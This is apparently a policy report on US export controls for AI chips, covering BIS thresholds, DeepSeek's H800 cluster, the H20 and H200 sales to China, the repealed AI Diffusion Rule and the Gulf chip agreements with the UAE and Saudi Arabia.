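Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 took about 250 billion operations per token, or roughly 3.7 × 10^24 for all 14.8 trillion tokens. That is about 39% of what 2,048 H800s could do in 54 days at their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, close to the 40% assumed earlier for an H100 cluster. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because its 8-bit calculations could run at up to twice that peak. Even so, it gives no sign that the slower links severely limited the cluster's performance.

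The limit was weak partly because Nvidia met it by slowing the NVLink connections inside each server, which were the fastest links in the cluster. The H800's 400 gigabytes a second over NVLink is the total for both directions, so about 200 can travel each way. The network card that connects each chip to other servers carries about 50. Even after the cut, the links inside a server were about four times as fast as the links between servers, which traffic across the whole cluster already had to use.

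DeepSeek's success with H800s does not show that link speed is unimportant. DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s, so nobody knows how much time faster links would have saved. Nobody knows how many months its engineers spent on workarounds either. V3's training run was also fairly small, about an eighteenth the size of GPT-5's. At the same pace, 2,048 H800s would need more than two and a half years for a run the size of GPT-5's. To finish sooner, DeepSeek would have needed many more chips, and communication generally becomes harder as a cluster grows.

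DeepSeek's engineers themselves list the speed of links between chips among the critical limitations of current hardware. They give a calculation for running a finished model like V3, rather than training it. Suppose each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token is a list of about 7,000 numbers, which travels to nine experts at one byte per number and comes back at two bytes per number:

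(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ≈ 6 million bytes

At 50 gigabytes a second, this takes about 121 microseconds. The chips alternate between two batches, so it happens twice in each of V3's 61 layers, for a total of 14.8 milliseconds per token. The model could therefore produce at most 67 tokens a second for each user. At the 900 gigabytes a second of Nvidia's GB200 racks, the limit rises to about 1,200. Zhao and colleagues stress that these are theoretical upper limits, but the difference suggests that link speed matters a great deal for anyone who wants quick answers from a large model.

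A much lower speed limit, or one that also covered the network between servers, might have had a larger effect than the 600-gigabyte rule. Some later proposals would limit how many chips can communicate at high speed. DeepSeek's success on H800s is not evidence against either idea.

### From link speed to density

BIS revised the rule in October 2023. It said it had learned that some chips below the old limits could train AI models nearly as well as the chips it had restricted. It did not name them, but the description fits the A800 and H800. The new thresholds do not depend on link speed, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China.

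In reply to one comment, BIS wrote that it was keeping the transfer-rate test in the revised entry for advanced chips, but the thresholds in that entry contain no such test. A weaker version remains in a lower category, 3A991, which covers chips with links of at least 150 gigabytes a second or a speed of at least 8 trillion operations a second. Chips in that category generally need no licence for China, but they fall under the supercomputer rule.

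If the rules had limited only a chip's total processing performance, a manufacturer could have divided one large chip into several small ones. BIS therefore also limited performance density, to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together equal a restricted one.

Suppose a chip has a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 810 square millimetres, about the size of an H100. Its density is 4,800 ÷ 810, or 5.93. If the manufacturer cuts the design into three, each piece has a TPP of only 1,600, but its area is 270 square millimetres and its density is still 5.93. The second line of this table catches it:

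| TPP | Performance density | Data-centre chips bound for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence, usually refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, usually refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | advance notice to BIS |

For the chips in the last two lines, an exporter can notify BIS and wait 25 days to learn whether it may go ahead, unless the chips are for a military user. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt below a TPP of 4,800, so that the rule doesn't cover more ordinary graphics cards as they improve.

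A manufacturer could still cut the chip in this example into four pieces, each with a TPP of 1,200, which is below every threshold. The buyer would then need 13 of them to match one H100, and extra connections between them. The density rule therefore makes this workaround expensive but doesn't rule it out.

BIS also extended the licence requirement to many other countries to make smuggling harder, though it expected to approve most exports to them. The rule was due to take effect on November 17, 2023, but according to IFP the government told Nvidia on October 23 to stop exporting H800s immediately. By then Chinese companies had had almost a year to buy A800s and about seven months to buy H800s. In 2022, BIS had defended acting quickly by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chips.

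Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. It does 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368. It uses the same silicon design as the H100, with an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. Its TPP is well below 4,800 and 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is too low for the two lines of the table that begin at 1,600, so it needed neither a licence nor advance notice.

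| Chip | TPP | Density | Links (gigabytes a second) | Restricted in October 2022? | Restricted in October 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | no | yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | yes | yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | no | yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | not yet on sale | no |

Nvidia's earlier H800 had the H100's full computing power but slower links, while the H20 has less than a sixth of that computing power and full-speed links. BIS no longer used link speed as a test, so Nvidia had no reason to reduce it.

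### The dispute over the H20

The H20 was below all the limits for individual chips, so only the supercomputer rule restricted its use in a large Chinese cluster. In April 2025 IFP argued that Chinese companies were probably already breaking that rule. It based this on the size of the 1.3-million-chip order from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and on a cluster that it believed Tencent had already built.

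Tencent's public code for its model Hunyuan-Large mentions H20s. The model's training reportedly took 3.5 × 10^24 operations. IFP calculated that a cluster below the supercomputer threshold of about 2,700 H20s would have needed four to nine months to train it, probably closer to nine. DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size in under two months. IFP concluded that Tencent had most likely used a larger cluster, which would be a supercomputer under the American definition.

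The argument is plausible, but the instructions in Tencent's code cover only fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a model they have already trained. IFP acknowledges this and cites an independent analysis as confirmation that Tencent trained the model on H20s.

The limit of 2,700 chips also depends on the TF32 speed. IFP lists the H20's full 32-bit speed as well, 44 trillion operations a second against 74 trillion, but does not explain why it uses the faster one. At 44 trillion, Tencent could have linked about 4,500 H20s and stayed within the rule. If the chips spent 40% of their peak speed on useful work, the training would then have taken about 151 days, compared with about 250 for 2,700 chips. (A footnote in IFP's paper gives a range of 67 to 151 days, which fits the larger cluster and contradicts the four to nine months in its main text.)

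Five months is a normal length for a large training run. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5's took 90 to 165 days. So on the full 32-bit reading, Tencent could have trained Hunyuan-Large without breaking the rule. To finish in two months, as DeepSeek did, it would have needed about 11,000 H20s, more than the rule allows on either reading. Tencent has not disclosed how long the training took, so the accusation remains unproven.

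IFP also thinks DeepSeek's cluster for V3 probably broke the rule, but this again depends on whether the rule counts TF32 speed or full 32-bit speed. The cluster's 2,048 H800s reach about 1,000 petaflops at TF32 speed, five times the limit, but only 137 petaflops at full 32-bit speed, which is below the limit.

There are reasonable arguments for both readings. Engineers normally use "single precision" for the full 32-bit format, and TF32 drops much of that precision. But the definition refers to the "maximum theoretical" capacity of the machine. For individual chips, the 2022 rule also classified each operation by its longest input or output, which in TF32 is 32 bits long. BIS could resolve the question with brief guidance.

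Even if Tencent did build a supercomputer, Nvidia may not have broken the law, because the rule depends on what the exporter knew. IFP argues that an order large enough for almost 500 supercomputers is a "red flag" under BIS's guidance. An exporter that sees a red flag must ask questions, and if the answers don't explain it, the exporter must cancel the sale or consult BIS. A company that avoids finding out can still be liable. At the full 32-bit speed, the order would still have filled about 290 supercomputers, which is almost as suspicious.

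The government acted that same month. Section 744.23 allows BIS to tell a company directly that it needs a licence for particular sales if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the goods will end up in a supercomputer, without having to prove that anyone has built one. Nvidia told investors on April 15, 2025, that the government now required a licence for H20s because of that risk, and warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion.

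IFP said in a note added to its paper that the government had told Nvidia that H20 exports violated the supercomputer rule. Nvidia itself described only a risk of future misuse and did not mention Tencent or any past violation.

The ban was short, and in July 2025 Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences for the H20. The supercomputer rule remained in force. When BIS opened a way to sell the more powerful H200 to China in January 2026, the conditions it published in the Federal Register still ruled out any sale that the end-use controls prohibit.

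## Limits on the size of sites worldwide: the AI Diffusion Rule, the Gulf agreements and the 2026 draft

The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 mainly targeted China. In January 2025 the United States began trying to limit how many AI chips companies could gather in countries that are not its adversaries. The AI Diffusion Rule set quotas for countries and companies, but the government dropped it two days before anyone had to comply. The United States then negotiated directly with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia over much larger sites. Early in 2026 BIS drafted a general rule with stricter conditions for bigger purchases, but withdrew it within weeks.

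### Three groups of countries

The AI Diffusion Rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to export the most advanced chips, those that already needed a licence for China, to any country. How easily a buyer could get them depended on where the buyer was located and where its parent company was headquartered.

The first group consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could generally buy unlimited chips for use there without a licence. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders, or rent out enough computing power for an outsider to train a very large model. A Chinese company could not get around the rule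 by opening a subsidiary in Germany, because its headquarters would still be in China.

China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, together with Macau, kept the strict rules they already had.

All other countries, roughly 150 of them, were in a middle group that included India, Brazil, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. BIS gave each country the same quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined. This is equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, though the rule doesn't give a number of chips. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its quota, and then refuse them. To stop companies from reserving chips they might never buy, the rule required a firm purchase order with each application and normally limited licences to one year.

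A government could have its country's quota doubled, to about 100,000 H100s, by giving the United States assurances about protecting the chips.

A buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence if it certified that it was within the limit. The exporter had to tell BIS about any shipment of more than 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s). A buyer that ordered the maximum every year for three years would have about 5,100 H100s, fewer than the 7,000 needed to train a model like GPT-5 within nine months.

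The exemption was looser for a country as a whole. BIS counted only licensed chips against the national quota, so 30 separate companies could have imported another 51,000 H100s a year under the exemption. They could not have used it to transfer the chips to a single owner within the country, but it did not address companies that kept their own chips and linked them together.

### Limits on trusted companies

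A country could also have more chips than its national quota, because BIS planned separate allowances for companies it trusted, which it called "validated end users". BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that these companies' chips would not count against the quota of the country where they were building.

Companies from the first group could apply for "universal" status, which let them build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation. In return they had to limit how they spread their computing power:

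- No more than 25% of it could be outside the first group of countries.
- No more than 7% could be in any one of those outside countries.
- An American company also had to keep at least half of it in the United States.

An American company that owned chips equivalent to a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home. It could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group, but only 70,000 in any one country, so it would have needed at least four countries to place all 250,000. These limits rose with the number of chips a company owned. They applied only to chips owned by the company and its affiliates, so a developer that rented most of its computing power would have had a much smaller total to divide.

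Companies from the middle group could apply for "national" status, provided their government had reached an arrangement with Washington. Each had its own allowance in each country, which increased over time:

| Period | Limit per company and country (million TPP) | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
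| Third quarter of 2026 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

BIS intended these clusters to lag about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. The early limits fit this aim well, with an allowance for the third quarter of 2025 of 80,000 H100s, the size of the world's largest cluster in August 2024. By the end of 2026, a company could have had 270,000 H100s. Extrapolation suggests that a frontier training run in mid-2026 would need about that many to finish within nine months, so the delay would have been closer to six months than twelve.

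A separate condition mattered more for training. A trusted company needed permission to train a closed model (one whose parameters the developer does not publish) with 10^26 or more operations outside the first group of countries, or to rent out computing power for another company to do so. The condition did not apply if an open model of similar ability already existed. On the assumptions used earlier, 50,000 H100s could reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days, so limits on chip numbers alone would not have kept such training out of the middle group.

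Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was below the threshold, so a company could have trained a similar model anywhere its chips were allowed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also set security conditions for trusted companies, which had to report their chips site by site every February and August, keep records for five years and cooperate with audits. They had to stop depending on advanced chips and certain networking equipment from Chinese companies. Their server halls could not have windows, and each site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm that brought a response within 15 minutes.

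### The case for the rule

BIS argued that large numbers of chips in third countries created a risk even if the buyers were friendly. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to obtain controlled chips. Someone could also steal a finished model from a foreign data centre and copy it anywhere, so the rule also restricted exports of the largest closed models' parameters.

The Biden administration also wanted the most important clusters to be in the United States and allied countries. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House warned against "offshoring" the technology and hoped the rest of the world would build its AI on American technology. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) described the rule as an attempt to reshape AI development internationally,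 a much larger goal than preventing smuggling.

BIS also argued that slowing the spread of the largest clusters and most advanced models would improve safety by giving governments and developers time to study each generation of models and prepare for its dangers before other countries could reproduce it. Businesses in the middle group could still use those models over the internet, because the rule did not restrict ordinary online access.

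The case is strongest for training, where a year's delay could matter and a developer needs many chips in one place. The rule could also have reduced smuggling by limiting how many chips reached countries with weak enforcement. But a country's quota of 50,000 chips would still have been far larger than any confirmed Chinese military purchase, so the audits and chip counts would probably have prevented more small diversions than the quotas.

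### Objections from companies and allies

Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) notes that Nvidia and other companies opposed the rule as soon as BIS announced it. Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American companies without making the country safer. Customers that could not buy enough American chips might turn to Chinese ones and build their software around them.

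That worry was reasonable in the long term but less convincing for 2025, when Huawei was making far too few chips to replace Nvidia in many countries at once. A quota that lasted for years would have given Huawei more time to increase production.

Allies had stronger grounds for complaint, because the first group included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members. The other 17, including Poland, Austria and Greece, were in the same group as countries with no alliance with the United States. Shipping restricted chips from Germany to Poland could have required an American licence, even though both countries belong to NATO and the EU single market. The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement, arguing that sales to EU countries were in America's economic and security interest.

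The equal quotas were also hard to justify. BIS gave India, with more than 1.4 billion people, the same 790 million TPP as Malta, with about half a million. The limit would have made no difference to most small countries, but India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia had plans that could easily exceed it. Those three would have had to rely on trusted companies and on negotiations with Washington.

The quotas were also fixed for three years, so a country with 50,000 H100s would have fallen further behind the largest training runs each year. The allowances for trusted companies increased every quarter, which avoided most of this problem, but a company had to pass a long security review to get one.

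### How the rule ended

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would repeal the rule. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS also justified the repeal by saying the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status", according to the research company Kharon.

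The complaint about complexity was fair. The rule had three new licence exceptions, two kinds of trusted company and separate limits for countries, companies and individual buyers, and some of those limits changed every quarter. But part of the complexity came from provisions meant to let harmless sales continue.

BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule but did not formally repeal it for the next 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, to examine the announcement. In *B-337935*, GAO found that the Commerce Department had only begun the repeal and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO also considered the order not to enforce the rule to be a rule itself under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules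 to Congress so that it can decide whether to overturn them. BIS had not sent the order to Congress.

The finding did not restore the quotas, and BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). The rule that repealed it also restricted renting computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this rule restored the earlier licence requirements for particular groups of countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

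### The agreement with the UAE

On May 15, 2025, the day companies would have had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, President Trump and the UAE's president presented plans in Abu Dhabi for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, with more than five times the power of Colossus 2. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, is building it. The campus is to include Stargate UAE, a single one-gigawatt cluster, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

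Colossus 2 has roughly 1,160 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At the same ratio, Stargate UAE would have about 1.2 million and the whole campus 5.8 million. These figures are rough, and newer chips would raise them, but Stargate UAE alone would be more than 20 times the UAE's basic quota under the Diffusion Rule.

The first stage is much smaller. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the developer completed two buildings meant for the first 200 megawatts. When full, they would hold chips equivalent to about 230,000 H100s. Under the Diffusion Rule, a single trusted company from the UAE could have had up to 270,000 H100-equivalents by then, so this stage might have been legal if the company had met the security conditions and got permission for any very large training run. The full one-gigawatt cluster would have needed the 2027 allowances of four such companies.

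Press reports in May 2025 described a preliminary plan to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. The licences that followed covered far fewer chips. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 A100s into the country and had a licence for another 60,400. Together these have the computing power of about 26,000 H100s.

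Later that month the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. If each is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, that is about 88,000 H100-equivalents, already more than the whole country's basic quota would have been.

A licence shows only what a company may buy, and evidence of deliveries is less complete. Aleria, another company in Abu Dhabi, deployed 16,000 Nvidia chips in 2026, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026). The deployment is part of an expansion that includes a data centre in the United States, so some of the chips may not be in the UAE.

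In July 2026 BIS went further and stopped requiring licences from the UAE's government and a list of approved companies. BIS (2026) presented this as carrying out the framework agreed in May 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out in *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* that other buyers in the UAE still need a licence for AI chips.

The list is in BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026). In August 2026 it covered these buyers:

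- UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The supplement does not limit the number of chips for any of them. Other companies can ask to join, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. As a result, licence figures since July no longer show how many chips the UAE may receive.

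### What the UAE gave in return

In May 2025 the UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to America's and to protect American technology from diversion. It also agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The Commerce Department said that G42's November 2025 licence depended on strict security and reporting requirements. However, export licence terms are generally confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with the detailed conditions of the Diffusion Rule.

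Security was a particular concern with G42 because of its past links with China. The company had used Huawei equipment, which it agreed to remove before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

The rule of July 2026 has an unusual requirement that G42 and Core42 become American companies by April 2027 or lose their licence-free access. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) gives the deadline as April 10, but under the supplement the approval expires on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. American ownership or incorporation would give Washington more legal power over the companies, though the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi. The deadline gives Washington some leverage over future deliveries, but much less over chips that G42 has already installed.

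Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) that it is unclear what the United States received for relaxing the controls so much. One answer is military help, since the Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the new access as recognition of the UAE's support during the war with Iran. That help may be a good diplomatic reason to sell chips, but it does not make a data centre harder to steal from or misuse.

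The deal also raised concerns about conflicts of interest. In the same rule, BIS promised to "favorably review" licence applications for chips and servers involving MGX, an investment company backed by the UAE. MGX had paid for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Warren criticised the decision and called on Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to testify about it. The reported facts do not show that the investment influenced the rule, but outsiders find it hard to tell security reasons from commercial or personal ones, which is a disadvantage of negotiated deals. A published quota that applies to every country leaves less room for suspicion.

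### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's plans are also large, but its buyers have less freedom. The main company, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In 2025 Humain planned about 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and roughly 6 gigawatts by 2034. Its first announced order from Nvidia was for 18,000 GB300s.

The Commerce Department gave Humain the same allowance as G42 in November 2025, up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent, with similar security and reporting conditions. The July 2026 rule covered only the UAE, so Humain still needed licences.

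In October 2026 Humain added 84 megawatts to its plans with Nvidia, including 50 megawatts for an American customer it has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). More than half of the new capacity would serve an American company, though the site and its owner are Saudi. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing capacity to power, 84 megawatts would hold about 98,000 H100-equivalents.

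This arrangement is common in the Gulf and makes a site's size a poor measure of what the host country gains. An American tenant can train its own model in Saudi Arabia without giving the Saudi government access to it. But the machines would be within reach of the Saudi authorities in a crisis, and in range of Iranian missiles. The Diffusion Rule's 7% limit would have kept any one American company from depending too heavily on such a site.

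Both countries have also tied their plans closely to one supplier, Nvidia. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, calls their projects a huge bet on the company and warns that its turmoil in November 2026 could complicate them.

### The draft of March 2026

While it negotiated with the Gulf states, the administration was preparing the general rule it had promised in May 2025. BIS sent a text called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on February 26, 2026. The agency's published agenda described the aim as a "more streamlined framework" for exporting American AI technology securely.

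Press reports in early March described a draft in which the conditions depended on the number of chips:

| Size of purchase | Main conditions in the reported draft |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | possible exemption, if the seller monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that prevented them from joining a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 chips | assurances from the buyer's government |
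| About 200,000 chips | inspections, and investment in the United States |

The draft's lowest tier dealt with a weakness in the Diffusion Rule's small-order exemption. A buyer with 1,000 H100s has far too few to train a frontier model, but 54 such buyers would have enough to train a model like Grok 4 within nine months if they could link their chips. The Diffusion Rule relied on certificates and annual totals, and the draft would have added a technical barrier to linking. However, a buyer who controls the machines may be able to remove any software that blocks linking.

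The top tier was close to the size at which training a frontier model becomes practical. A frontier training run of the size extrapolated for mid-2026 would take about a year on 200,000 H100s.

If the draft treated all chip models alike, counting chips instead of computing power would have let sites become more powerful as chips improved. By the GB300 figures above, 200,000 GB300s can do as much as 500,000 H100s, and could finish the same run in under five months. A limit in TPP automatically allows fewer chips when each chip is more powerful. The Diffusion Rule's national quota, for example, would have allowed 50,000 H100s but only about 20,000 GB300s.

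The inspections and the investment requirement would also have served different purposes. Inspectors can check whether the chips are still in the building and perhaps who is using them. Investment in the United States would increase America's share of the world's computing power, but a buyer could pay for a data centre in Texas and still give a Chinese company access to its data centre at home. Richer countries could also meet the investment requirement more easily than poorer ones, regardless of how well they protected the chips.

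The White House announced the draft's withdrawal on March 13, 15 days after BIS had submitted it, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the federal rulemaking blog Chemical Facility Security News. BIS had not published the draft, so companies had no chance to comment on the tiers, and there is no evidence of how the tiers would have worked in practice.

### What each approach limits

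The Diffusion Rule's quotas limited how much computing power a country or company could have, while the UAE's list limits who may buy chips without a licence. The draft's tiers would have limited how large a purchase could be before governments became involved.

| | Diffusion Rule | UAE rule of July 2026 | Draft of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | TPP per country or company | approved buyers | chips per purchase |
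| Maximum size | 50,000 H100s per country, doubled with assurances; more for trusted companies | none for approved buyers | no fixed maximum in the reported tiers |
| Main safeguard | licences, chip counts and audits | choice of buyer; private terms | monitoring, assurances and inspections |
| What can get around it | many small buyers linking their chips | misuse by an approved buyer | splitting one purchase into several |

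Only the quotas would have directly limited how many copies of a finished model a country could run, because they counted chips wherever they were. Counting chips this way is too crude for limiting training, since chips scattered over many small sites are much less useful for it. Tiers based on the size of a purchase or site suit training better, but they do less to limit a buyer who wants many separate machines to run copies of a model.

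Negotiated deals can fit a particular country best. Washington can ask one company to remove Chinese equipment and another to make matching investments. But officials must negotiate each new deal and then check that the other side keeps its promises. A government that knows it is important to Washington for other reasons, such as a war, can also hold out for easier terms.

For example, a Polish company that wanted 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could have bought them under the Diffusion Rule as a trusted company, because 100,000 was exactly the limit for that quarter. As an ordinary buyer, it would have needed slightly more than Poland's entire quota, even after the quota had been doubled. Under the later draft, the Polish government would have had to give assurances.

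By December 2026 neither system was in force, and the restored rules required no licence for Poland. The company could buy 100,000 H100s, or as many more as Nvidia could supply. Humain would need a licence for the same order in Saudi Arabia, while G42 could buy the chips for Abu Dhabi without one until at least April 2027.

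## Clusters inside China: H200 sales and Huawei's linked systems

A Chinese company that wants a large cluster at home can import American chips under licence or buy Chinese ones. The import route reopened in January 2026, when BIS began to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to China. The US government approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers in six months, but few had reached the mainland by November, mainly because the Chinese government held them back.

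The second route depends mostly on Huawei, which makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Chinese law allows this, even though BIS says some of the chips need a US licence. Huawei can already link enough chips for a large cluster, but Chinese factories cannot make many of these chips.

### What the January 2026 rule allows

President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's similar MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% payment to the government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

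The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so its TPP is about 15,800. The MI325X comes to about 20,900, just below the limit. A GB300, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, would score about 40,000, so BIS would still normally refuse it. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia cannot design a new one to fit the limits, as it did with the H800 and the H20.

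BIS capped the total volume separately for each product. For the H200, a company may send China and Macau at most half the computing power it has shipped in H200s to customers in the United States since the chip's launch. If Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s in the United States, it could send 1 million to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, cites an estimate of just under a million.

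This cap will hardly grow once American customers stop buying H200s, and US data centres are already retiring them, according to Tang and Tran. However, the cap does not limit how many chips one buyer may have or link together.

The exporter must also explain how the Chinese buyer will screen its customers and guard the site, and confirm that the chips are not for military users or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Military and blacklisted organisations may not use the chips remotely, and companies that rent out the chips may not give those organisations remote access to models trained on them.

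Another condition forbids a company that rents out the chips from passing on the parameters of a model trained on them to anyone not on the list, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba from publishing such a model, because anyone could download it. The rule makes no exception for open models, though BIS may not have intended this result.

The conditions deal less with cluster size. A cluster of 1,493 H200s is large enough to be a supercomputer under the American definition. The threshold is the same for H100s because the two chips have the same 64-bit speed. BIS writes in its introduction to the rule that a sale must not break the end-use controls, but exporters do not have to specifically rule out use in a supercomputer. In practice, BIS has approved orders many times larger than 1,493 chips.

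Every shipment must pass through the United States, where an independent laboratory tests a sample to confirm the chips' performance. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so this detour also lets the US government collect its 25% as an import tariff. BIS still normally refuses direct shipments from Taiwan to China and sales to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is therefore more likely to get permission to install H200s in Beijing than in Malaysia.

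The laboratory can identify a chip but can't monitor what happens to it in China. Tang and Tran warn that buyers could redirect chips after import or hide behind shell companies, and that American officials have little power to check. The ban on unauthorised remote use has the same weakness, since the Chinese buyer is largely responsible for enforcing it.

### The ceiling of 75,000 chips per company

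The published rule sets no limit per company. On March 2, Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had discussed a limit of 75,000 chips per company, and that AMD's MI325 chips would count towards it. The limit was only a proposal at that stage. Officials had earlier set an upper bound of about a million chips for the whole country.

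Later figures suggest that 75,000 was not a firm limit on each company. Washington approved 75,000 chips for Alibaba but 150,000 for Tencent, which might mean Tencent received two licences of 75,000. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, instead gives an allowance of up to 100,000 chips per company.

On the assumptions used earlier for the H100, clusters of H200s would need these times for training:

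| H200s in one cluster | GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25 FLOP) | Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP) | A run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 191 days | 4 years | 20 years |
| 75,000 | 25 days | 193 days | 2.6 years |
| 150,000 | 13 days | 96 days | 1.3 years |

A company with 75,000 H200s could therefore complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, the largest known run of 2025, in a little over six months. Finishing a run of the size extrapolated for mid-2026 within nine months would take about 270,000 chips. Four companies would have to pool their allowances of 75,000 each in one place, or one company would have to add many Chinese chips.

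The limit restricts running finished models less than training new ones. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, so two H200s can hold a 100-billion-parameter model that needs three H100s. With 75,000 H200s, a company could run about 37,500 copies at once, 50% more than with the same number of H100s.

### What Washington approved and what arrived

The Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the figures in November, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approved shipments included 43,000 chips for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, in addition to those for Tencent and Alibaba. If all 879,000 were H200s, they would have about four-fifths of the computing power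 of Colossus 2.

All four of those companies are on the Pentagon's list of businesses it believes have ties to the Chinese military (Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026). The list does not itself prohibit chip sales. BIS uses its own definition of a military user, so it could approve sales to a company that another part of the US government regards as a military supplier.

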